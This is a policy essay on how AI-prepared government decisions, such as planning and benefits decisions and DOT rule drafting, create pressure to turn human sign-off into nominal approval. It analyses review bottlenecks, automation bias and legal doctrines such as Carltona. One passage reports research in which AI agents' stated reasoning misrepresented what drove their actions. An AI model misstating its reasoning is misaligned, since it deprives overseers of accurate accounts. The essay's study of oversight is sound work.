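# Competitive Pressure to Remove Human Sign-Off from AI-Run Government Administration

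## What human sign-off is and why it might be lost

Many government decisions about individuals, such as granting a permit or refusing a benefit, take effect only after an official approves them. AI systems now prepare a growing number of these decisions and can draft them much faster than anyone can read them. The official's approval may therefore become the slowest and most expensive part of the work. Governments that are short of money, facing an emergency or competing with one another might then gradually stop requiring it.

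### A house extension, from application to approval

A homeowner in England who needs planning permission for an extension sends drawings and a form to the local council. The council checks that the application is complete and consults the neighbours. A planning officer looks up the policies and constraints that apply to the site (such as a conservation area or a protected tree), writes a report, and judges whether the extension would dominate the street or shut in the house next door. If the council has delegated such cases to its officers, the officer also makes the decision. The homeowner has no permission to build until the decision is made.

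Since May 2026, a few councils have used an AI tool for part of this work. The tool, now called PlanAssist, gathers the documents, finds the relevant policies and drafts an initial assessment. The housing ministry, MHCLG, is developing it with Google DeepMind and the firm Faculty. *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (Urbanist Architecture, 2026), a guide for applicants, describes a trial that has grown from three councils to 15 and requires a qualified officer to review every assessment before a decision. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026), Google DeepMind's own account, reports a cut in assessment time of up to 58 percent.

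The government's promises about the tool are hard to reconcile. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) states an aim of halving processing times from eight weeks to four, and a long-term goal of "near instant processing for routine decisions". It also promises that a human planning officer "will always be involved in the decision-making process". Processing cannot be near instant if an officer spends even twenty minutes on a file, so both promises can be kept only if "involved" comes to mean less than reading the case and approving it. The government's press release of the same week, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, uses the firmer phrase "humans retaining final sign off".

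### What counts as sign-off

Sign-off means that an identified official must approve a decision before it takes effect. If the official does nothing, the decision does not take effect. This default distinguishes sign-off from several other controls that are also called human oversight.

If officials only have the power to stop a system, its decisions keep taking effect until somebody intervenes, and intervening often halts the whole system even when only one case was wrong. The intervention may also come too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks may not work on AI systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own, partly because some of their actions are irreversible. An appeal depends on the affected person suspecting an error and finding the time to contest it, and hardly anyone appeals against a permit that the council granted them by mistake.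 An audit checks a sample of decisions after they have taken effect. It can reveal that a system refuses too many valid claims, a pattern that an official approving one case at a time could easily miss, but it does not help claimants outside the sample unless the agency reopens their cases.

The phrase "human in the loop" covers all of these. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists positions the human may hold, from approving a plan to investigating an incident, and notes that each comes with different information. For example, someone who approves only the outline of a plan cannot catch an error in its details.

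Sign-off can be examined or nominal, and the signature looks the same either way. Examined approval is sign-off by someone who had the time, information and authority to refuse, and who looked at the case. Nominal approval satisfies the rule without anyone examining the case. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), on how AI developers hand their own decisions to AI agents, suggests telling the two apart by planting deliberately flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers override. A council could do the same with draft planning assessments. It should plant omissions as well as misstatements because, as Urbanist Architecture point out, a report can look complete even when it leaves out a constraint.

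Human sign-off can go from careful examination to nominal approval without anyone ordering the change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, also weakens review.

The absence of a human reader matters more for some decisions than for others. When a benefit rate follows mechanically from a claimant's age and contributions, an official has little to judge. The decision on the house extension is discretionary, meaning that the law leaves the official a choice between lawful outcomes, and two competent officials could decide it differently.

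### What the approval is meant to secure

One purpose of human sign-off is to catch errors before they do harm. Nevada's employment agency contracted with Google for a tool that reads the evidence in an unemployment-benefit appeal and drafts the ruling, which a human referee must then sign. The Nevada Independent reported that when the agency tried the tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong state law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency said it had fixed both faults. A referee who knows the file could catch mistakes like these before a claimant lost money. But referees come to know the evidence partly by writing the ruling, and the tool is meant to shorten that work. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, state officials expected the time needed to write a determination to fall from several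 hours to five minutes in some cases.

Sign-off also makes a person answerable for the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "tracing" for the requirement that a system's behaviour can be followed back to a human who understood it and could influence it. Nominal approval only partly meets this requirement, because the person named cannot explain the outcome. That person may also take the blame for a draft they had no time to read.

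Finally, an official who must sign can refuse to. A policy that needs ten thousand signatures gives many people the chance to object, delay or resign. If software carries out the same policy, the government needs far fewer people to cooperate. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that very capable AI could push states towards a "despotic Leviathan" with far greater powers of surveillance and control, and they name automating discretionary decisions inside agencies as one route.

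Some of these purposes can be served without a person signing off on each case. A good audit may find systematic errors better than tired reviewers do, and a minister can answer to parliament for a system as a whole. The chance to refuse is harder to replace, because it requires a person with power over the case before the decision takes effect. But keeping that person can slow decisions. Nevada wanted the tool because appeals had been pending since the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, and waiting years for a ruling harms a claimant even if the ruling is careful.

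### Six steps by which approval can shrink

A government can abolish sign-off in stages. It can start with officials who decide with a machine's help and end with officials who hear only complaints, moving through several workable arrangements that each cost a little less than the one before.

| Step | What the official does | What happens if the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Machine advice | Decides the case, with research or a recommendation from the system | No decision |
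| 2. Draft approval | Approves, changes or rejects each machine-written draft | No decision |
| 3. Batches or silence | Approves many drafts at once, or has a set time to object | A batch waits; under a silence rule every case passes |
| 4. Exception review | Sees only the cases that the system flags | Flagged cases wait; all others pass |
| 5. After-the-fact audit | Checks a sample of decisions already in effect | All decisions stand |
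| 6. Appeal only | Acts when an affected person complains | All decisions stand |

Nevada's design is at step 2, and PlanAssist is between steps 1 and 2. Sign-off in the strict sense ends partway through step 3, because someone still approves a batch, however cursorily, but under a silence rule a case can take effect without any official acting on it. From step 4 onwards, most cases are fully automated decisions, which take legal effect with no human involved in the case. Whoever sets the threshold for flagging then controls how many cases officials see. Lowering the flagged share from a fifth of cases to a twentieth might take only a change of settings, with no new law or announcement.

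Step 6 is weaker if the appeal body uses the same methods. The Nevada tool drafts rulings on appeals, so a claimant who contests a machine's decision could have the appeal decided by a hurried referee working from a second machine's draft.

Moving down the table is not always a loss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as proper practice under certain conditions. It holds that humans cannot approve every action once AI agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends checkpoints, monitoring and batch review according to each action's risk and reversibility. Approval requirements would relax as agents prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* would likewise keep case-by-case human control for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. It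 also says that approving each action of a long-running agent is impossible by construction. This is only a limited problem for administrative sign-off, which applies to the decision with legal effect. The planning officer does not have to approve each document search, although a bad search can spoil the draft.

The worry is that governments will move down the table because review is slow or expensive, whether or not anyone has shown that the system is reliable.

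### How governments use AI agents in late 2026

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 35 of 36 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, already use AI in at least one area of government. It also found that governments have trouble measuring AI's impact and seldom involve users in a sustained way. Both weaknesses matter for steps 5 and 6, which depend on somebody finding out when decisions go wrong.

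Agents are a newer development. *Governing with agentic AI*, a statement published in September 2026 by the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, describes a shift from tools that answer questions and support decisions to systems that pursue goals with more autonomy. A person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step. The group's members, who come from governments in different parts of the world, expect real value from such systems but say that capabilities are developing faster than the governance arrangements needed to keep them safe and trustworthy. The statement gives the members' own views, not the OECD's. Sign-off depends on whether a person approves the individual result, which their description leaves open.

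Ukraine's Diia.AI carries out government services through a chat interface, Abu Dhabi's TAMM is building conversational access to procedures that cross several agencies, and Estonia is deploying an assistant called Bürokratt (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026, *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents*). The United Arab Emirates has announced the most ambitious plan, to move half of government sectors and services to agentic AI within two years (ORF Middle East, *Roundtable roundup agentic AI for government services*). Canada's federal government has published a *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* for its departments, arguing that a system that can act needs stronger oversight and auditability than one that only produces text.

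So far, organisations that use agents seem to keep human approval for the actions they fear most. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews with developers, companies and public bodies. According to a Korean summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), none of the 25 organisations had deployed agents with unlimited autonomy, and they commonly required human approval for irreversible actions such as payments or deleting data. The researchers had approached 74 organisations, and those with good controls may have been more willing to talk. Still, the findings are some evidence that approval does not disappear as soon as organisations adopt agents.

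### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting sign-off to disappear anyway rests on five claims.

1. Review becomes the bottleneck. Once machines prepare cases quickly and cheaply, the time officials need to read them limits how many decisions an agency can issue.
2. Bottlenecks attract pressure to remove them. Applicants want answers, finance ministries want savings, and the reviewer stands in the way of both.
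3. Emergencies speed the removal, and governments do not fully reverse it. This is the ratchet effect: governments withdraw only part of the powers or shortcuts that they adopt in a crisis.
4. Rivals penalise governments that keep review. Under regulatory competition, governments change their rules to attract or keep people, firms, investment or standing, and slow approval becomes a handicap.
5. No counterforce is strong enough. Courts, statutes, better-designed review and international agreements may delay the process, but they do not stop it.

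If all five hold, sign-off will become nominal or disappear, even if no one planned it. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) about government by AI agents describes accountability eroding through "a series of procurement decisions" rather than an open grab for power. Writers on AI risk call the wider process gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence because institutions no longer need them to participate.

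Each premise can fail separately, with different consequences. The first fails when something other than review delays the decision. A planning application, for example, also waits for consultation replies and revised drawings, and faster drafting shortens neither wait. Bullock and colleagues cite a tax department whose fraud-detection model correctly identified fictitious firms, as inspections confirmed. The department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the results, so removing a reviewer would not have helped.

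The reason for the second premise is economic. Oversight is costly, and *Regulating AI Agents* observes that it can undercut the main attraction of agents, their ability to work without supervision. But instead of removing sign-off, an agency under pressure can hire reviewers, simplify its rules or let people wait, as agencies often do now.

The third and fourth premises mostly affect how quickly sign-off is lost and how many governments lose it. Without them, a single government could still lose sign-off to ordinary budget pressure, though more slowly, and a country that wanted to keep review could pay to do so. The fourth premise is also doubtful for much of what governments do, since few people would emigrate to get a faster decision on a house extension.

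The fifth matters most. Approval could survive real and lasting pressure if a court, a statute or a determined public protected it. It could also survive for some decisions and not others, because people will defend human approval of an order taking a child into care but not of a parking permit.

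## Why human review becomes the slowest step

A hypothetical agency receives 100,000 licence or benefit applications a month, and an official must sign off on each one. Reading and deciding a case takes ten minutes. An official who has 120 hours a month for this work, after meetings, training and leave, completes 720 reviews, so the agency needs 139 reviewers. The figures are illustrative, but they make it possible to work out what happens to the queue, speed and cost when machines do everything except the review.

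### How the queue grows

The 139 reviewers can complete 100,080 reviews a month, which leaves almost no spare capacity. If applications rise by 5 percent, nearly 5,000 cases a month go unreviewed, and the backlog grows until the agency changes something.

Now suppose volume rises tenfold, to a million applications a month, and the agency keeps the same staff. If officials still spend ten minutes on each case, the backlog grows by about 900,000 a month. Someone who applies at the end of the first month waits nine months for a decision, and someone who applies at the end of the first year waits nine years. To avoid a backlog, officials would have to cut the time per case to one minute. They would still approve every decision, and the agency would appear to perform very well because it issued so many.

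The workload is the number of cases multiplied by the minutes each one takes, so longer applications increase it just as more applications do. If reading time doubles, the original 100,000 applications need 278 reviewers.

Some of the extra volume may come from the agency itself. The agency initiates penalty notices, inspections and reassessments of existing benefits, and it can open many more of these cases once each one costs very little to prepare.

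### Why faster machines soon stop helping

Suppose that one application takes 60 minutes of work in all. Preparation (checking documents, looking up the rules, drafting the decision) takes 50 minutes and review takes the other ten. Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented in 1967 as an argument about computer design, gives the gain from speeding up only one part of a process:

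speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. In the example, p is 50/60. If machines prepare cases ten times faster, preparation takes five minutes and the whole case takes 15, so the process is four times faster. If they are a hundred times faster, the case takes 10.5 minutes and the process is 5.7 times faster. The ten minutes of review remain however fast the machines are, so the process can never become more than six times faster.

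Further improvements to the machines therefore speed up the work less and less, while any cut in review time speeds it up more. An agency whose machines are already ten times faster could reach the sixfold speed-up by halving review to five minutes, without improving the machines. A manager who wants another large gain in speed will look for it in human review.

### Review as a share of the cost

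At $60 an hour, the 50 minutes of preparation cost $50 and the ten minutes of review cost $10. If a machine does the preparation for 50 cents, review still costs $10, but its share of the cost of a case rises from 17 to 95 percent.

| | People prepare cases | Machines prepare cases | Machines prepare ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a month | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Preparation | $5 million | $50,000 | $500,000 |
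| Review | $1 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Total | $6 million | $1.05 million | $10.5 million |
| Review as share of total | 17% | 95% | 95% |

At the original volume, cutting review from ten minutes to one saves $900,000 a month whether or not machines prepare the cases. That is 15 percent of the budget before automation and 86 percent after it. A finance ministry that needs to spend less will then find little else to cut. If volume grows tenfold after automation, the saving rises to $9 million a month.

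The machine's cost of 50 cents a case would probably keep falling. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question. If the machine's cost per case fell 13-fold in a year, it would drop from 50 cents to less than four cents, saving only 46 cents on a case that would still cost more than $10.

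Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. They also find that the decline slows as a performance level ages, from 66 percent a quarter when it is new to 32 percent two years later. An agency that always wants the best model may not save at all, because running the most advanced models costs 3 to 18 times more each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). Even if preparation in the example cost $5 a case, ten times the assumed amount, review would still make up two thirds of the total.

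It is less certain that a machine can do all 50 minutes of preparation well enough. Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Those tasks differ from benefit claims and licence applications, but if an agency's drafts fell short in the same way, reviewers would have to redo part of the preparation. If that raised review time from ten minutes to 20, even instant preparation would make the process only three times as fast, and the agency would need twice as many reviewers.

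### The US Department of Transportation's drafting plan

The US Department of Transportation plans to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini model. ProPublica reported the plan in January 2026 from department records and interviews with six staff members. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. Two attendees remembered him saying that it could produce a proposed rule in minutes or even seconds. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, later told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes.

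Zerzan's target was 30 days from the first idea to a draft ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Such work can otherwise take months or years. If Gemini needs 20 minutes, people's work takes up nearly all of the 30 days, so a further cut would have to come from there.

The plan left the remaining 10 to 20 percent to the staff, who also had to catch the model's errors. One employee understood the presenter to mean that their jobs "would be to proofread this machine product". By Amdahl's law, doing 80 to 90 percent of the work instantly makes drafting at most five to ten times faster, and only if the human part takes no longer than before.

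Human review may well take longer when AI writes the first draft of a rule. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that an agency has to confirm for itself that a rule's reasoning is complete and reliable, especially when the drafting tool is prone to error. He thinks this could require as much human oversight and judgment as ordinary rulemaking. US courts strike down rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem. Ascher believes that proofreading a model's output may not satisfy the law, though he concedes that no court has tested the argument. The demonstration also gave some reason for caution. The presenter typed in a topic and Gemini returned something that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one employee recalled that the actual regulatory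 text seemed to be missing.

Several officials cared more about speed than quality. "We want good enough", Zerzan said, according to the meeting notes. Justin Ubert, a division chief at the department's transit agency, told an AI summit that many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down. He predicted that people would eventually only monitor interactions between AI systems.

These are statements of intent, and some come from employees' memories of a presentation. When ProPublica published its article, the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called the claim marketing. But some officials in a large agency do regard human work as the obstacle, which is consistent with the argument.

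### Applications and complaints written with AI

Once the department proposes a rule, it must consider public comments, which Ascher notes can number in the hundreds of thousands or even millions. People and firms can now use AI to write these comments, as well as applications, objections and appeals, so the volume can rise without any decision by the department.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) looked for such surges in 12 countries. Language models found and researched candidate services, and a person checked the results. A service counted only if AI could plausibly have made applying easier or less expensive, demand had visibly changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. Of 2,288 candidates, 84 met these criteria, and in 58 of those the attribution came from government officials.

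Nearly all of the 84 cases involved people using a chatbot to write legal-sounding text and then submitting it by hand. Requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50. Some letters to German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, ran to more than 4,000 pages. In the worked example, this means that both the number of cases and the minutes per case are rising. If each rose by half, the agency would need 2.25 times as many reviewers.

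Firms also add to the volume. Schmitz and colleagues cite claims-management companies, which have long used templates to submit compensation claims in bulk and take a share of the proceeds. In the Netherlands, objections to municipal property valuations became such a burden that a reform stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain requests.

The most detailed counts come from US federal courts. People without a lawyer filed about 23,000 new suits a year between 2005 and 2022, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). They filed 31,478 in 2024, 41,490 in 2025, and 29,323 in 2026 by May. The study behind these counts, Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), covers more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those of prisoners. The self-represented share rose from a long-run average of 11 percent to 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year.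 The cases also became "heavier", with more motions in each for a judge to deal with, according to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*.

The study cannot prove that AI caused the increase, as Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out, because court records do not show who used a chatbot. Some of the evidence does fit that explanation. Shah and Levy found the increase in types of case that rely on formulaic documents and not in more complex ones. *The New Pro Se*, a separate study of about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise, from 11.33 to 16.94 percent, which remained after adjusting for earlier trends. Judges have to read the extra cases whatever the cause, but the cause matters for forecasting, because a rise that comes from AI will probably continue as the tools improve and more people learn to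 use them.

German figures are more mixed. Schmitz and colleagues report that some social courts attribute most of a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and the contents list of Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* has a heading on the growth of urgent cases through the use of AI. Across North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, new suits in the social courts rose 9.3 percent in 2025, to 66,308, and pending cases rose 4.3 percent. But the same courts received 89,384 suits in 2018, well before ChatGPT, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). Ordinary changes in law and the economy can evidently move the caseload more than AI has so far. Germany's jobcentres received 501,667 objections in 2025, about 18 percent more than the year before, according to osna.fm's *Jobless Benefits Disputes and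 Lawsuits Surge in Germany*, which attributes the rise to frustration with the benefit system.

Complaints bodies have seen steeper growth. Сизов (2026) reports in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* that complaints to the UK's Housing Ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, and that those to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau increased fivefold over the same period. Thomas (2026) reports in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* that Newport City Council in Wales has described a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing".

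Most of these people still submit their requests themselves, but that may not last. In *When AI meets weaponized incompetence*, Beckett (2026) describes building an agent to email requests for European Commission documents after months of being ignored or refused. Many such requests will be legitimate, but a claim from someone who was always entitled to a benefit and could never manage the form adds as much to the queue as a made-up one.

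Officials are often not allowed to skim submissions. The German judges' association NRV (2026) notes that courts must carefully examine even AI-generated submissions, parts of which may be irrelevant or false. It warns that courts could become overloaded and claimants could wait longer.

### Could the agency keep up?

The tenfold queue grew so quickly because the agency kept the same 139 reviewers. Before machines prepared the cases, nearly 700 other staff did. If the agency retrains all of them as reviewers, it can complete about 600,000 full ten-minute reviews a month, six times the original number. The old budget of $6 million pays for a similar number, about 570,000 machine-prepared cases with full review.

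None of the increases in courts and complaints offices was that large. An agency that spent its savings from automation on reviewers could handle even a fivefold rise in cases, provided each case took no longer to read. It would run short of reviewers if it kept the savings and laid off the staff, but that is a budget choice that the speed of the machines doesn't force it to make.

Amdahl's law limits how quickly an agency can finish one case, not how many cases it can finish in a month. Reviewers work in parallel, so the agency can handle more cases by adding reviewers. With 1,389 of them, it could spend ten minutes on each of a million applications a month.

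Finding reviewers may be difficult because they need to know the rules, and a court cannot recruit judges in the month when a surge arrives. Some institutions keep up. The social court in Detmold received 11.3 percent more cases in 2025 but closed 6.7 percent more, and its backlog shrank slightly, according to Sozialgericht Detmold's *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025*. But the social courts of North Rhine-Westphalia as a whole, including Detmold's, closed 5 percent fewer suits that year.

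AI can also help the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer spends six of the ten minutes finding the relevant pages in the file and four judging what they mean. A perfect search tool would cut the review to four minutes, so the same staff could review two and a half times as many cases, and the maximum overall speed-up would rise from sixfold to fifteenfold. The official would still look at the evidence, but a real tool may miss a document. An agency could measure how often this happens by having a second official read some of the same files without the tool.

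Governments can also reduce the number of applications. In 14 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, the authorities made applying harder. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation based on the sender's internet address. These measures are quick to introduce and have worked in earlier surges, and Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to rely on them again. They doubt that flooding will cause acute operational collapse, and found the strain so far to be moderate. But fees and compulsory appointments deter poor and vulnerable people most, so officials have time to read every application partly because some people entitled to apply have given up.

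Other reactions are closer to what the argument predicts. Authorities in Germany and Japan dismissed consultation responses in batches, and in 21 of the 84 cases the government introduced AI tools of its own. Most of those tools handle one step, such as analysing the sentiment of public comments, so the official stays in the process and the official's part becomes a larger share of the remaining work.

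Delay can also come from outside review, as when a planning application waits for consultation replies or a claimant is slow to send a missing payslip. In rulemaking these waits are long. Zerzan's 30 days end when the White House review begins. The public then comments, the agency replies and issues a final rule that often runs to hundreds of pages, and litigation may follow for years. If a rule takes a year to draft and another year to get through the later stages, cutting the drafting to one month shortens the whole process from 24 months to 13. Faster drafting could also lengthen the later stages, since more proposals would reach the same White House reviewers and a careless rule is easier to challenge in court.

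Some agencies may not want to be faster. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments knowingly tolerate, or even deliberately maintain, burdens that stop people from claiming what they are entitled to, and that many budgets assume only some eligible people will apply. The Commission's slow replies to Beckett kept documents out of public view. An agency has little reason to remove a slow reviewer when approving a case costs it money or embarrasses it, though it might gladly automate refusals.

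## What officials do when there is too much to sign

An official with more decisions to approve than time to read them can ask for more staff or let people wait. If neither is possible, the official can delegate the signing or keep signing without reading. Delegation usually requires a statute or a court ruling, which leaves a public record, and a person still handles each case. Signing without reading requires no permission, and the signed files look the same as if the official had read them.

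### Land patents and officers' commissions

In the early United States, the president signed every land patent, the document that transferred public land to a private owner. As settlers bought more land, he fell behind. The General Land Office's *Statement of the number and cost of patents*, in the papers of Congress for 1832, concerns patents that the office had prepared but the president had not signed.

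On 2 March 1833, Congress authorised a secretary, with a salary of $1,500, to sign land grants for the president. Boggs, a student worker in a university library who looked into the signatures on its land grants, writes that the president's growing duties had left him little time to sign each one. Andrew Jackson was the last president to sign them himself.

The secretary soon had a great deal to sign as well. In the year to November 1837, the land office issued 135,000 patents and had yet to record another 81,682 sales, according to *History of Public Land Law Development*. One person signing all those patents, eight hours a day for 300 days, would have had about a minute for each. That is too little time to investigate a claim, so any real checking had to happen earlier, when staff entered each tract on the office's survey maps. In 1848, Congress passed *An Act to amend an Act*, which let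 the president appoint an assistant whenever the secretary could not sign the patents "in reasonable time", but only until the backlog was cleared.

Britain relieved Queen Victoria of a similar task in 1862. She signed twice for each army officer, first to make the appointment and later on the commission, the formal document that certified it. By the second signature, the officer was already doing the job and drawing the pay, as Parliament noted in the preamble to *An Act to enable Her Majesty to issue Commissions to the Officers*. The Act let her order that commissions be issued without her signature. For most army officers, the commander-in-chief and a Secretary of State signed instead, though the Queen could still sign any commission she wished. She made an order under the Act within two months, according to The Gazette, the government's official journal.

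After the change, the Queen still signed the paper approving each candidate, while a Secretary of State signed the commission, under forms that The Gazette printed in 1873. A later order in The Gazette, from about 1889, dealt with first commissions that she had authorised but never signed. Parliament has since relaxed the rule further, and under the amended Act one Secretary of State's signature is enough unless the order requires another.

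In both countries, the transferred signature only certified a decision that somebody had already made. The reforms are therefore good precedents for letting a machine print a name on a permit after an official has decided the case, but much weaker precedents for letting the machine decide it.

### Carltona and the official who decides as the minister

British law went further during the Second World War by allowing a minister to pass on the decision itself. Wartime regulations let the Commissioners of Works requisition property, and a civil servant, an assistant secretary in the works ministry, used this power to take over a factory. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the owners argued that a commissioner should have decided personally, as the UK Supreme Court recounts in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)*.

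The Court of Appeal rejected the argument. Lord Greene said that ministers had too many functions to attend to them all, and that officials normally exercised them under the minister's authority. "Public business could not be carried on if that were not the case," he said. Illingworth discusses the doctrine that grew from this ruling in *Medieval institutions and god-like technology*. According to the essay, the official acts in law as the minister and does not receive a delegated power, so the decision is the minister's own. The rules that normally require someone who delegates a power to keep close control of its use therefore do not apply, and the minister need never hear of the case.

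Even so, a person judged whether to take the factory, and a minister still had to answer to Parliament for the result. Lord Greene added that a minister would also have to answer for giving important work to someone too junior.

The courts have also set limits on delegation. In 1973 the government detained the Northern Irish politician Gerry Adams without trial, under an order that a junior minister had approved. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled the detention unlawful because the Secretary of State had not considered the case personally. Lord Kerr relied mainly on the wording of the legislation, but he also weighed the seriousness of the consequences and thought that deciding such cases would not have overburdened the Secretary of State.

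Illingworth fears that this ruling will cause delay. An official with an urgent case cannot easily predict whether a court will later find it serious enough to need the minister, so cautious officials will send cases to the minister. The minister could then have so many cases that each gets very little personal attention, even though the rule was meant to secure that attention for grave decisions.

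### Whether the reasoning covers a machine

Lord Greene argued that a minister may rely on thousands of officials because nobody could decide every case alone. AI adds to the number of cases, and once there are too few officials to handle them, the same practical need might seem to justify relying on software. The minister could still answer to Parliament for what the software did.

But later courts described the stand-in as a person. In the deportation case *Oladehinde*, Lord Griffiths said the decision must be made by "a person of suitable seniority" for whom the Home Secretary accepts responsibility. Illingworth infers that a minister must consciously choose who decides and have reasonable grounds for accepting responsibility. He doubts a minister could do this for a system whose reasoning nobody can explain, but would allow a system if the minister had good evidence that its decisions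 were explicable, fair and unbiased.

When Illingworth wrote in 2020, many systems gave a result without reasons. Current systems can write a page of reasons for any decision, but may misstate how they reached it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which AI agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions. A minister who relied on such text would know little more about how the system reached its decision than one who was given no reasons.

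In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) also cautioned against assuming that the Carltona principle extends to an automated system, since legislators often had no such system in mind when they created the power. He sees little difficulty when an official uses AI as an aid, more when people merely supervise a system that decides individual cases, and more still when the decision is discretionary, because whoever holds the power is legally expected to consider the particular case.

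An official's signature does not necessarily make a decision lawful. Sales recalls a 1992 case in which a Home Secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice without making his own decision. He suggests that an official who uses an automated system could decide lawfully if they exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the outcome, and considered all the relevant data. Nominal approval would not meet these conditions. But Sales was giving a lecture, not a judgment, and a claimant would still have to prove that the official had not read the file.

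Other lawyers have found the existing rules a poor fit for algorithms. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, observes that the British doctrine against delegating decisions was meant to keep judgment with the person Parliament chose, but has come to permit a great deal of delegation. He concludes that the doctrine faces serious challenges in accommodating algorithms. In Australia, Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, notes that public law by default holds a human responsible for using a statutory power, and advises scepticism about automating such powers until the systems meet the law's standards.

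Carltona therefore supports only part of the argument for automation. The number of decisions explains why ministers cannot make them all, but not who is fit to make them instead. Lord Greene relied on a department of experienced officials, whom a minister can question about a case or remove from the work. A legislature could still pass a law replacing those officials with software, much as Congress and Parliament replaced the signatures of a president and a queen.

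### Signing without reading

Delegating sign-off works only while there are enough deputies to do it. When the deputies are overloaded too, they can save time only by looking at each case less closely.

The US Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals against deportation orders and other rulings by immigration judges, faced a large backlog under President George W. Bush. His attorney general, John Ashcroft, made review by one board member the norm, instead of the usual panel of three. He also widened the use of "affirmance without opinion", a short standard order that upholds the judge's ruling without giving reasons. Many more migrants then took their cases to the federal courts, where some judges criticised the quality of the decisions that reached them.

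Under the new procedure, a member could still read the file carefully and agree with the judge, but the order looked the same either way, so the migrant could not tell whether the member had read it. Agreeing also took less work than disagreeing, because a member could uphold a ruling with a standard form but had to write an explanation to overturn it. An official who receives machine-written drafts faces the same imbalance, since approving a draft takes one click and rejecting it means working out what is wrong and writing something better.

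Police officers sign large numbers of traffic-camera citations and are supposed to check the images for each one. In Baltimore, drivers received red-light citations bearing the electronic signature of an officer who had died. The signature was therefore not evidence that any living officer had checked the images.

ProPublica reported that doctors at the private health insurer Cigna had rejected batches of claims that software had selected, within seconds and without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputed the account. If the report is right, the doctors' approval protected the company's money more than it protected the patients, because the quick option was to refuse payment. People who approve drafts without reviewing them let through whatever the drafts propose, so the effect of their approval depends on who designed the drafts and what they wanted.

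### Why reviewers stop looking

Automation bias is part of the explanation, along with time pressure. Mitchell and colleagues connect it with several related habits. People who see a machine's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it, an effect called anchoring. People who monitor a system that rarely fails become complacent. When decisions are routine, people rely on quick, habitual judgment and find it hard to switch to slower analysis mid-task when an unusual case calls for it.

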